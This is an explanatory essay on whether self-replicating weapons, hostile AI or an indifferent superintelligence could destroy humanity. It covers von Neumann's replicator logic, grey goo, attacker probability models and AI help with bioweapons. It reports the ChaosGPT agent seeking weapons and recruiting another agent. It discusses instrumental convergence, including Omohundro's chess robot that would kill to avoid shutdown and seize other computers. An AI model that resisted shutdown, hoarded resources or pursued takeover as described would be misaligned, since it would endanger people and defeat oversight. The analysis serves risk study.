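# Hostile AI, indifferent AI and self-replicating weapons: how realistic the threats are

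## The scenarios and the terms

People who warn that machines could kill a large share of humanity, or all of it, have two different threats in mind. Some worry that a person, a group or a state will build machines as weapons, and that those machines might copy themselves and spread beyond anyone's control. Others worry about an artificial intelligence (AI) far more able than any human and indifferent to whether people live or die. The theory of self-copying machines dates from the 1940s and the idea of runaway machine intelligence from the 1960s. Public debate often conflates the two threats, although an objection to one may not apply to the other.

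### Four scenarios

A self-replicating machine makes working copies of itself, which can make further copies. Someone might build one as a weapon because a small release could grow into a large force without further effort by the attacker.

A replicator built as a tool for mining, manufacturing or medicine could also escape by accident and keep copying itself out of whatever it finds. The engineer K. Eric Drexler gave this fear its popular name, "grey goo", in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In this scenario, tiny self-replicating machines consume living matter to make more of themselves. The name also covers deliberate releases. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, preferred the term "global ecophagy", roughly the eating of the environment. A press report, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), summarises a later paper in which Drexler argued that large-scale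 manufacturing with molecules does not need self-replicating machines, though runaway replicators remain possible under the laws of physics. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler went further and called the scenario "an obsolete distraction", though he held that advanced nanotechnology raises other serious concerns.

A hostile AI is one whose goals include harming people. Its makers may have given it that goal, or the goal may have resulted from a design flaw. An indifferent superintelligence has some other goal, and harms people because they are in the way or because they are made of, or live on, something it can use.

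These cases differ in whether the maker intended destruction and whether the machine itself aims at harm. A killing can look deliberate to the victim whatever the machine's aim, so the second distinction needs a test. A workable one is to call an AI hostile if it would hurt people even when it could reach its goal just as easily without doing so, and indifferent if it would then have no reason to hurt them. By this test, an AI that kills people only to stop them switching it off counts as indifferent, because it would have no reason to kill them if that threat went away.

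| Scenario | Did the maker intend destruction? | Does the machine itself aim at harm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-replicating weapon | Yes | Not if it is a simple replicator; yes if its maker also gave it harm as a goal |
| Escaped replicator | No | No |
| Hostile AI | Sometimes | Yes |
| Indifferent superintelligence | No | No |

A simple replicator no more aims at harm than a bacterium does, so the table can have a "yes" for a weapon's maker and a "no" for the weapon itself. The escaped replicator and the indifferent superintelligence have the same answers. Both would kill by using up or altering things that people need. People can stop a replicator by finding a way to block the one process it repeats, but a superintelligence could foresee the block and plan around it.

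Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, which began in a science fiction magazine in January 1963, supplied the model of a machine that is both hostile and self-replicating. The Berserkers are war machines built by a race called the Builders to exterminate a rival. They did so and then exterminated the Builders, who had either failed to secure their own immunity or lost it through a malfunction. They now cross the galaxy destroying all life, though they sometimes spare human collaborators who are useful to them. Killing is their goal, whereas an indifferent AI would kill only in pursuit of some other goal. The stories also illustrate how a machine can go beyond its makers' intentions, since the Builders wanted to destroy only their rival.

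### How a machine can copy itself

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the first rigorous account of machine reproduction in a 1948 lecture, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He imagined a machine in a reservoir full of simple floating parts of about a dozen kinds, and asked whether a machine made of such parts could assemble another exactly like itself. The parts in his early versions included rigid girders, muscles, organs that weld or cut, and elements that pass signals.

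There is a good reason to doubt that a machine can build a copy of itself. A machine needs a complete plan of whatever it builds, so to copy itself it must carry a plan of itself. But the plan is then part of the machine, so it must contain a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann quantified the difficulty in a later model, where a machine is a pattern of cells on a grid. By his method of description, a machine that fills a rectangle of n cells needs a description of at least 2n + 12 cells, which is too large to fit inside the machine.

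His way out uses three devices and a stored description:

- The constructor, A, builds any machine whose description it receives.
- The copier, B, duplicates any description it receives, without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, runs the other two in order, attaches the duplicate description to the new machine and cuts the new machine loose.

Call the three together D, and write I(D) for a description of D. Now attach I(D) to D. The controller first has the constructor read I(D) as instructions, and the result is a second D, complete but with an empty place where its description should go. The controller then has the copier duplicate I(D) and puts the duplicate in that place. Where there was one D + I(D), there are now two. (In lectures of 1949 von Neumann had the copying come first, which changes nothing in the logic.)

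The machine has to both follow the description and copy it. If it only followed I(D), it would build a D without instructions, and the line would end after one generation. If it only copied I(D), it would produce more descriptions but no new machine. Using the description twice also removes the regress, because I(D) has to describe only D, not itself. The copier supplies the new machine's I(D), and a copier of fixed size can handle a description of any length because it only reproduces what it is given. The definitions aren't circular either, because A, B and C are each fully specified before anyone chooses D as the thing to build.

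Von Neumann thought a machine that tried to copy itself by inspecting its own body would probably fail. It would have to stimulate a working part to find out what state the part was in, and the stimulus might set off other parts, changing the original during the copying. Reading a description doesn't change it. He also suspected, but did not prove, that self-copying without a description would lead to logical paradoxes.

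Living cells use the same two-part scheme. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* point out that ribosomes translate genetic information into proteins, while polymerases duplicate the DNA. Von Neumann had the scheme before Watson, Crick and Franklin worked out the structure of DNA, although biologists already knew that DNA carried the genes.

The description in von Neumann's scheme can include a further device F, which the machine then builds each time it reproduces. F could be anything, including a weapon. Random errors in the description can also be inherited. Most errors that affect A, B or C leave the offspring sterile, but after an error in the part that describes F, the machine can still reproduce, and later generations inherit the changed F. If a designer put a safety device into F, the machine could therefore lose it through an error and still reproduce, which is roughly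 one of the two explanations Saberhagen offers for the fate of the Builders.

The scheme proves that machine reproduction involves no contradiction, but much less about whether anyone can build such a machine. Von Neumann assumed a supply of finished parts and set fuel and energy aside. He admitted in the 1949 lectures that starting from given parts threw out half of the problem, perhaps "the more important half". *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, adds that the design could not maintain itself and would have been very vulnerable to damage. The grid version was also large for its day, needing about 200,000 cells for one machine and its description, and no one ran even a simplified form on a computer until 1995.

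### Growth by doubling

Suppose that every machine makes one copy of itself in a time T, and that originals and copies all carry on copying. Starting from one machine, the number N after a time t is

N = 2^(t/T)

The doubling time, T, is how long a population of replicators takes to double. The population grows slowly at first and then very fast. The standard illustration is a passage from Drexler's 1986 book, reprinted at length in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004).

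Drexler pictured a replicator smaller than a living cell that would work by molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building products by mechanically positioning atoms and molecules. It would have robot arms, a simple computer and a reader for a coded tape of instructions. He estimated that its parts would contain under 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. He also assumed that it could place a million atoms per second, since fast enzymes process almost a million molecules per second. At that rate it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, about as long as a bacterium takes to replicate under good conditions.

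Ten hours are 36,000 seconds, which gives 36 doublings:

N = 2^(36,000/1,000) = 2^36 = 68,719,476,736

So there are about 69 billion replicators after ten hours. If the copies could not themselves copy, the original would have made 36.

If its atoms are carbon, one of these replicators has a mass of about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, so 69 billion of them weigh only about 1.4 milligrams. Reaching Drexler's next figure, a ton in less than a day, takes about 65 doublings from the first replicator, or roughly 18 hours. The population therefore grows from 1.4 milligrams to a ton in the eight hours after the point where the example usually stops. A release of this kind would be hard to notice while it was still small enough to clean up easily.

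Drexler continued the calculation until the replicators outweighed the Earth, which took less than two days, and then pointed out that the bottle of chemicals would have run out long before. The formula holds only while every machine has unlimited energy, unlimited material of the right kind and some way to get rid of its heat, and while no copy breaks down. If any of these conditions fails, T lengthens or growth stops, which is why physical limits matter so much to the threat. Even without shortages, the result depends heavily on T. Reaching 69 billion always takes 36 doublings, but that means 36 days at one copy a day and 36 years at one copy a year, which would give people time to respond.

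### Which scenarios are weapons of mass destruction

The usual official meaning of "weapon of mass destruction" goes back to August 1948, when the United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments had to decide which weapons fell outside its remit. Its definition lists atomic explosive weapons, weapons of radioactive material, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. It then adds any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the other weapons on the list. (United States criminal law uses the phrase much more loosely, so that it takes in an ordinary bomb or grenade.)

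A self-replicating machine built to kill on a large scale would fit the clause on future weapons. Some self-replicating weapons already qualify, because the list includes lethal biological weapons and contagious germs copy themselves. An escaped replicator might do the same damage, but it would be an industrial accident, because nobody made or used it as a weapon. A hostile AI fits the clause if its maker built it to cause destruction on that scale. Otherwise, it is doubtful that it counts.

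An indifferent superintelligence might use weapons of mass destruction or cause as much destruction as they do, but it would not be one itself, because its makers would have built it as a product or a research system. A ban on weapons would therefore not cover a project whose makers intend no harm.

### Superintelligence and the singularity

Superintelligence here means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program that beats every human player does not qualify, because it is better at only one task.

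The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic account of an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

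Good's argument resembles one von Neumann made in 1949 about machines that build other machines. He suggested that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones, in a process that can become "explosive". But replication produces more machines of the same ability, whereas Good's process produces machines of greater ability, and its doubling time may change. If the first doubling of ability took a time T and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of doublings would take less than 2T in total (since T + T/2 + T/4 + … adds up to 2T). If each doubling instead took twice as long as the last, progress would soon become very slow. Good's argument gives a reason to expect further improvement, but little indication of how fast it would be or where it would stop.

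The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made "singularity" the common name for the outcome. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He would be surprised, he wrote, if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He used "singularity" to mean a point past which existing models of the future stop working, because minds greater than human ones would be driving events. He traced the word to von Neumann, who had used it in a conversation that the mathematician Stanisław Ulam later recalled.

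Superintelligence is a level of ability, while the singularity is a supposed turning point at which machines improve machines so fast that people can no longer predict or steer events. A superintelligence could arrive after decades of steady work, without a singularity. Neither term implies anything about what the machine would want. The claim that it would probably be indifferent to people rests mainly on the orthogonality thesis (almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal) and instrumental convergence (systems with very different final goals would have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival).

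## The case that someone could build machines to destroy

People who fear a deliberate catastrophe do not have to assume that machines will acquire aims of their own. Their argument has four steps:

1. Technical progress makes it cheaper to kill very large numbers of people.
2. As the cost falls, more people and groups can afford to do it.
3. Some of them want mass death, or will risk it to gain an advantage.
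4. A weapon that copies itself removes the limit that production used to set, because the attacker has to make only one.

If these steps hold, the danger grows even without people becoming more violent, because the few who want to kill on a large scale get better tools. Many weapons fit the first three steps, but only self-replicating weapons fit the fourth. Contagious germs already fit it, but no one has built an artificial machine that can feed on its surroundings and multiply in the open.

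### Weapons that need no factory

Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* that devastating the Earth with nuclear weapons would require great quantities of special hardware and rare isotopes, but doing it with replicators would require only one speck made of common elements. Freitas and Merkle reprint two of his examples. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real plants and leave animals nothing to eat. Tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Drexler also expected governments to find tiny machines more useful than bombs, because they could use the machines to infiltrate and control a territory, not just destroy it.

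His later view that factories do not need self-replicating machines is more reassuring about accidents than about weapons. A manufacturer that does not need replication has no reason to add it, but an attacker might want the replication itself.

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought the argument to a wide public. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, compared the weapons of the twentieth century with three newer technologies: genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually required large programmes. Joy thought that individuals and small groups would be able to misuse the newer technologies without rare materials or large programmes. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and thought self-replication would amplify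 it. He also worried that companies were developing these technologies for profit, with no clear line between civilian and military uses, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories.

Joy expected a breakthrough within about twenty years that would make molecular assemblers possible, but it did not come. Umbrello and Baum (2018) wrote in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that manufacturing with atomic precision did not exist and might not be feasible. Joy's argument applies better to biology, because self-replicating organisms already exist and an attacker only has to obtain or alter one.

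Biology also gives the second step a plausible mechanism. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, points out that the knowledge needed to cure genetic disease also helps people to cause it, and that every society wants the cures. He imagines hospitals whose staff write viruses for individual cancer patients. If the world had as many hospitals per person as the European Union, there could be 200,000 of them, and perhaps a million people who engineer viruses every working day without ever having set out to learn how to make a weapon.

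### Who would want to use one

Someone who set out to cause human extinction would have to be omnicidal, which Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, defines as wanting every other human to die. He or she would also have to be suicidal, in the sense of placing no value on surviving the catastrophe. (An omnicidal actor, in the usual looser sense, is a person or group that would kill everyone if it could, which takes in both traits.)

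Very few people meet both conditions. North Korea and al-Qaeda want to change the world in their favour, and even a suicide bomber dies so that his own side can win. Torres knew of no notable group that met both. The members of Heaven's Gate, an American cult, killed themselves in 1997 but did not try to kill anyone else. Torres sees more danger in individuals with private grievances, such as school shooters who expect to die, and in the most extreme environmentalists and apocalyptic believers. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) adds some negative utilitarians, who hold that morality aims only at reducing suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this view seems to imply that humanity should be destroyed, since the dead do not suffer. Someone who acted on it would want a weapon that left no survivors, and Torres thought self-replicating nanobots were the most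 reliable candidate among the technologies then foreseen.

Part of Torres's argument is that several past attackers would probably have pressed a "doomsday button", but this is a guess. A teenager who murders his classmates has shown that he will kill people he knows and resents, not that he wants to kill everyone.

*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* separates four aims a dangerous actor might have: to kill a large part of humanity, to destroy civilisation, to set off worldwide violence or an apocalyptic war, or to cause extinction. Only the last requires an actor who wants to kill everyone. A group that hopes to survive a catastrophe and rule afterwards could pursue one of the others, so there are more possible attackers than Torres's two conditions suggest.

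A weapon-maker could also build a hostile AI. Most early work on AI safety dealt with mistakes, such as a badly chosen goal. In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) argue that AI made malevolent on purpose could be a much more serious problem. Their list of possible makers includes armed forces, governments, companies seeking a monopoly, criminals, doomsday cults, people in despair, and people so sure AI is harmless that they ignore all caution. Computer security researchers publish weaknesses so that others can fix them, and Pistono and Yampolskiy want the same openness here, though they withhold details that would help an attacker. They focus on two conditions that would favour such a project, secrecy and the absence of qualified outsiders who could stop it.

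Few of the makers on this list want everyone dead. A company's AI that hurt people only as a means to a monopoly would not count as hostile. A cult that wanted an AI to kill everyone would need the AI to keep that goal, so it would face much the same control problem as people who want an AI to be kind. The cult might have an easier time, because destruction is probably simpler to specify than human welfare and the cult would not mind unintended damage.

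### Many actors with small chances

Sotos uses a simple formula to show how a small chance per person can become a large chance overall. Let N be the number of people or groups that could end civilisation, p the chance that any one of them does so in a given year, and t the number of years. One actor gets through one year without doing it with probability 1 − p. If the actors behave independently, all of them get through all the years with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N × t times. The chance of catastrophe is therefore

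1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

To estimate N for biotechnology, Sotos searched a database of medical research and found that almost 180,000 people had their names on five or more articles about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He claims only that roughly this many might be able to exploit some future discovery to end civilisation, not that they could do so now. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) also considers a much smaller figure of 2,755, the number of billionaires on that year's *Forbes* list, on the assumption that an attack would take a great deal of money as well as knowledge.

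Suppose that 180,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing the catastrophe. Over 50 years,

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^(180,000 × 50) ≈ 0.9999

Now suppose that only 2,755 people have the means and that the chance for each is one in a billion. Over the same 50 years,

1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^(2,755 × 50) ≈ 0.00014

Catastrophe is almost certain in one case and has a chance of about 1 in 7,000 in the other. Mixing the assumptions gives the values in between:

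| Chance of catastrophe within 50 years | N = 2,755 | N = 180,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p = one in a billion per year | 0.014% | 0.9% |
| p = one in a million per year | 13% | 99.99% |

With 180,000 capable people, the chance that at least one would build machines to destroy ranges from under 1 percent to near certainty, depending only on p, the chance that any one of them would. Nobody has measured p, and intuition is little help in choosing between one in a million and one in a billion, because both sound small.

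Experience would be slow to settle it, too. If 180,000 people had the means for ten years and p were one in a million, there would still be about a one-in-six chance that nothing happened. A quiet decade would therefore be only weak evidence against that value. The quiet decades so far are weaker evidence still, because so few people have had the means. (For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts N at about 2, the leaders of the United States and Russia.)

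The assumption of independence matters as much. Suppose that p averages one in a million, but that everyone's p depends on a shared condition, such as whether a universal defence works. Suppose also that there is a 90 percent chance that the defence works and p is zero for everybody, and a 10 percent chance that it fails and p is one in 100,000. With 180,000 people and 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is then about 10 percent, not 99.99 percent, although the average p is the same. Sotos describes his results as the best case for any given average p. That is right if people merely differ from one another, since a single person who is certain to act is enough to cause a catastrophe, but not if their chances rise and fall together.

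Defences can lower N a good deal, but Sotos gives a better reason to doubt that they will bring it to zero. There may be a vast number of possible attacks, each of which needs its own defence. Someone must also detect the attack, identify the germ, and make and distribute the remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease takes hold.

### Motive and competence in practice

Since no one can read p off a table, the behaviour of past attackers and weapon-makers is the nearest thing to evidence about it.

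The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state will build weapons that reproduce. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972 and then secretly enlarged its programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, said that it produced smallpox by the ton and that planners intended contagious agents for distant targets such as American cities. Other researchers doubt some of his details, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

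There is no good evidence that the Soviet Union ever used these weapons in a war against another state. Its programme is therefore much stronger evidence that states will build such weapons than that they will release them. The programme was also expensive. The replicator already existed in nature, but turning it into a weapon took as many staff as a large industry.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, was willing to kill on a large scale but lacked the competence to do so. It was not omnicidal in Torres's sense, because it expected its own members to survive a final world war, but it was willing to help start that war. In the early 1990s it tried to make biological weapons and failed, in part because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, which killed 12 people by Torres's count and made up to 5,000 ill. The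 sarin was impure, and a purer batch would probably have killed many more. These failures count against Joy's view that knowledge alone will be enough, since much of the relevant knowledge was in libraries and the cult could not apply it successfully, even with plenty of money and several trained scientists.

The best-known attempt to use an AI against humanity achieved nothing. In April 2023 an anonymous user took Auto-GPT, a free program that let a language model set itself tasks and carry them out, and told it to destroy humanity. The agent, called ChaosGPT, searched the web for powerful weapons, posted threats on Twitter and tried unsuccessfully to recruit another AI agent. Auto-GPT had been released only days earlier, which suggests that when a tool is open to everyone, someone will soon try the worst instruction. But the user had good reason to expect that nothing would happen and may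 have meant it as a joke or a warning, so the episode is poor evidence of what people would do with a tool that worked.

### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

Aum had money and motive but not enough expertise, which AI systems offer. This would matter most for biological weapons, because the difficulty of making them lies largely in the skill required. A nuclear weapon also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and good advice does little to make either easier to get.

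AI companies began to treat this as a practical possibility in 2025. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution against biological and chemical weapons with ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

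Tests of AI models' knowledge have given people reason to worry. In *Virology Capabilities Test*, Götting and colleagues (2025) gave virologists and AI models difficult questions about laboratory problems. The virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent.

However, access to AI models' answers did not clearly help novices do laboratory work in one trial. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet without them, then set them laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that about 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, against nearly 7 percent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group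 did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance.

On this evidence, a lack of practical skill still held novices back in mid-2025. The trial does not show whether this remains true with the stronger models released since. It also did not test people with some training, the group Sotos was trying to count. They may gain more from AI than novices do because they can carry out its advice.

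If AI does supply the skill, it raises N and might also raise the average p. Someone who spends ten years learning to handle dangerous viruses works among colleagues who may notice signs of trouble, while someone who gets the same ability from AI in a few weeks may work alone. Keeping the most capable models private would help only for a time, because better methods keep lowering the cost of training a model of any given ability, and smaller groups could eventually train their own.

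### Weapons that nobody can recall

The main objection is that no rational state would want such a weapon. A weapon that copies itself is hard to aim and perhaps impossible to recall, so it could kill the attacker's own people. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn made a similar case in 1960 against a "doomsday machine", an imaginary device that would automatically destroy the world if an enemy attacked. He granted that it would frighten an enemy, but rejected it because its owner could not limit the consequences if it failed. A government that wants territory or obedient subjects would have even less use for a weapon that destroys both.

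But a government might want the weapon as a threat. A suicidal threat can be more credible if the government making it gives up the power to back down. The Soviet Union partly did this with Perimeter, a system designed to retaliate even if the country's leaders were dead. It became operational in the mid-1980s, and Western writers call it "Dead Hand". Leaders could activate it in a crisis. If it then lost contact with the high command and its sensors detected nuclear explosions, a small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but, by most accounts, left the decision to the crew.

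A state might also believe that it can aim the weapon. Joy thought that nanotechnological weapons could be built to affect only one region or only people with certain genes, so using them would not have to be suicidal. An attacker could similarly protect its own people from a contagious germ by vaccinating them. But the attacker might be mistaken, because a copying error could remove the weapon's limits, just as it could remove a safety device in von Neumann's scheme.

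Even a weapon that its owner never means to use can escape. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The outbreak ended because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, but the same programme also worked on smallpox, which does. Torres uses a hypothetical case to show how quickly such risks add up. If 500 people each had a 1 percent chance per decade of setting off a doomsday device by accident, the chance of at least one doing so within the decade would be 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 percent. This calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which is doubtful here too, because real laboratories have shared safety rules and learn from one another's accidents.

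Rivalry gives governments another reason to begin the research. *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of a later book that Drexler co-wrote, describes a scenario in which several power blocs race to develop molecular manufacturing. Their strategists keep finding ways for whichever bloc is ahead to strike first safely, while defences look possible but unlikely to be ready in time. The scenario is not evidence, and it does not show that anyone would choose an uncontrollable weapon, because a safe first strike would require one that its owner could control. But it explains why governments that do not want such a war might still do the research, which could lead to accidents.

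The objection does not apply to people who want to kill everyone, since a weapon that nobody can stop is ideal for them. Such people have so far been few and poorly resourced. States have had the means to build such weapons, but also strong reasons not to use them. The most extreme version of the threat would require the cost to fall far enough for people who want to kill everyone to afford what only states can afford now.

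Joy hoped that governments would see this and stop in time. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969. Joy thought the Americans stopped because they realised that the weapons would take enormous effort to create, but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. The Soviet Union had the same reasons to stop, but it kept building biological weapons after signing the treaty that banned them.

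## The case that a superintelligent AI would be indifferent to us

Anyone who fears a self-replicating weapon has to explain who would want to build and release it. The fear of an indifferent superintelligence does not depend on such a person. The argument for it has five steps:

1. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
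2. The first superintelligence will probably have a final goal that gives people no weight.
3. Almost any such goal will give the AI reason to gather resources and remove threats (instrumental convergence).
4. The AI will be able to do both, even if people resist.
5. People will die as a result, either as a side effect or because the AI removes them as a precaution.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Short versions of the argument often leave out the claim about the AI's actual final goal. The orthogonality thesis cannot replace that claim, because it concerns only which combinations of intelligence and final goal are possible.

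The best-known short version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Taken literally, this is a weak argument, because all living people together make up roughly one part in 15 trillion of the Earth's mass, and an AI that needed atoms could find nearly all of them elsewhere. The line works better as shorthand for everything people live on, such as land, air, sunlight and a narrow range of temperatures. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, emphasizes resources that people need to survive and that an AI might use for something else. Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It,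 Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

### Two senses of "morally indifferent"

An AI might be morally indifferent, meaning that moral reasons do not affect what it does. Even if someone proved to it that an act was cruel, it would act no differently. Or it might be indifferent in the sense that its goals give people no weight.

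An AI can be indifferent in the first sense and still be safe. If its only final goal were to keep every living person healthy and free, it would not care that murder is wrong, but it would prevent murders as persistently as another AI might make paperclips. Conversely, an AI that did respond to moral reasons could be dangerous. It might conclude that morality requires as much happiness as possible, and replace people with beings that produce more happiness from the same resources.

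The danger therefore comes from goals that give no weight to human life. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrated this with a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. If someone keeps trying to unplug the robot, it has a reason to kill that person, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) points out that nothing in its goal "gives a negative weight to murder".

Neither sense requires the AI to feel anything. The philosopher John Searle objected that a machine without consciousness cannot have real malice, so the idea of superintelligent computers setting out to destroy us is unrealistic. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* responds by quoting the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who said the concern is "the ability to make high-quality decisions". The quality of a decision here means how well the action serves the system's goal. Searle may be right about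 malice, but the chess robot example does not depend on it.

### Whether intelligence would bring good goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the orthogonality thesis its standard form. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The thesis is hard to deny on that definition, because a planner searches for actions that score well against a goal, and replacing the goal does not make the search worse. Bostrom's examples of possible goals include counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island and calculating the decimals of pi forever. He allowed some exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

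In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, and the mathematics is the same whatever earns the reward.

Moral realists, who think there are moral truths independent of anyone's opinion, have a serious reply. A superintelligence would know far more than we do about physics and mathematics. If morality is also a matter of fact, it would be strange for the AI to remain ignorant of that subject alone. Once it understood that killing people is wrong, they argue, it would not kill them.

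Moral truths would protect us only if they exist, the AI discovers them, the discovery moves it to act, and they favour keeping us alive. The claim that the discovery would move it to act is the most doubtful. Philosophers call this internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motive not to do it. Even if internalism is true, the motive could be weak, and Bostrom points out that an AI might have another desire strong enough to override it. An AI might also lack whatever faculty is needed to fully grasp moral truth and still be excellent at planning. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

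The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think this defence concedes too much. They argue that the orthogonality thesis needs a narrow notion of intelligence, as skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, whereas the claim that AI will surpass us at everything needs a general notion, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. If so, the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The objection does expose a gap in loose statements of the case. However, a system could reflect on its goals at length and still keep them, because it would need a standard to judge them by, and its existing goals might be the only one it had. It could also be dangerous without having every human ability, since skill at planning, engineering and persuasion might be enough.

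Some sceptics about AI catastrophe accept this point. Caplan (2016), an economist who went through Yudkowsky's premises one by one, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

The thesis still proves less than people sometimes think. According to *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom's defence relies on final goals that are stable and overwhelming, and he claims only that an AI could have such goals. Human motives are usually neither stable nor overwhelming. And if an AI could have almost any goal, it could also have the goal of protecting people.

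### Why the goal might leave people out

Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that cared only about the decimals of pi than one with humanlike values, because the first goal is much simpler to specify. That reasoning applies to an AI whose goal a programmer writes down. Developers of today's leading systems instead adjust billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well, and nobody specifies the model's goals, if it has any.

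Yudkowsky and Soares build their case on this method. A score depends on behaviour, so training cannot by itself distinguish an AI that cares about people from one whose different goal produced the same behaviour in training. The two AIs might behave very differently once they had options they never had during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. It produced people who like sex and sweet food, and those people invented contraception and artificial sweeteners.

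The comparison with evolution is limited because evolution had no plan, whereas developers can choose examples of kindness, look for bad behaviour and retrain the model. Language models are also trained on vast amounts of human writing, so they can at least learn the idea of human welfare. The behaviour of present models is some evidence of how well this training works, though people can still limit what any of them does.

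Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI could pick up many human values and still produce a future we would hate. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they imagine a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty. It might make people repeat the same "best" day for ever. They don't expect this outcome, because engineers who could get that close could probably get the last value right too.

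But a safe AI might not need all our values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has questioned how humanlike its motives have to be. An AI with strange tastes would be safe enough if it reliably refused to kill people or take power from them. Yudkowsky and Soares concede something similar. They think engineers might one day build an AI that does what people mean without anyone having to list every human value, but that present methods are nowhere near good enough. The remaining dispute is about engineering, and arguments about the nature of intelligence can't settle it.

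### Why different goals might lead to the same means

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explained the reasoning with the example of a chess-playing robot. Even without greed or a fear of death, the robot would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then win no more games, and a reason to break into other machines, because more computers would help it play better.

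Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most adults, for example, feel no urge to file a tax return but do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans.

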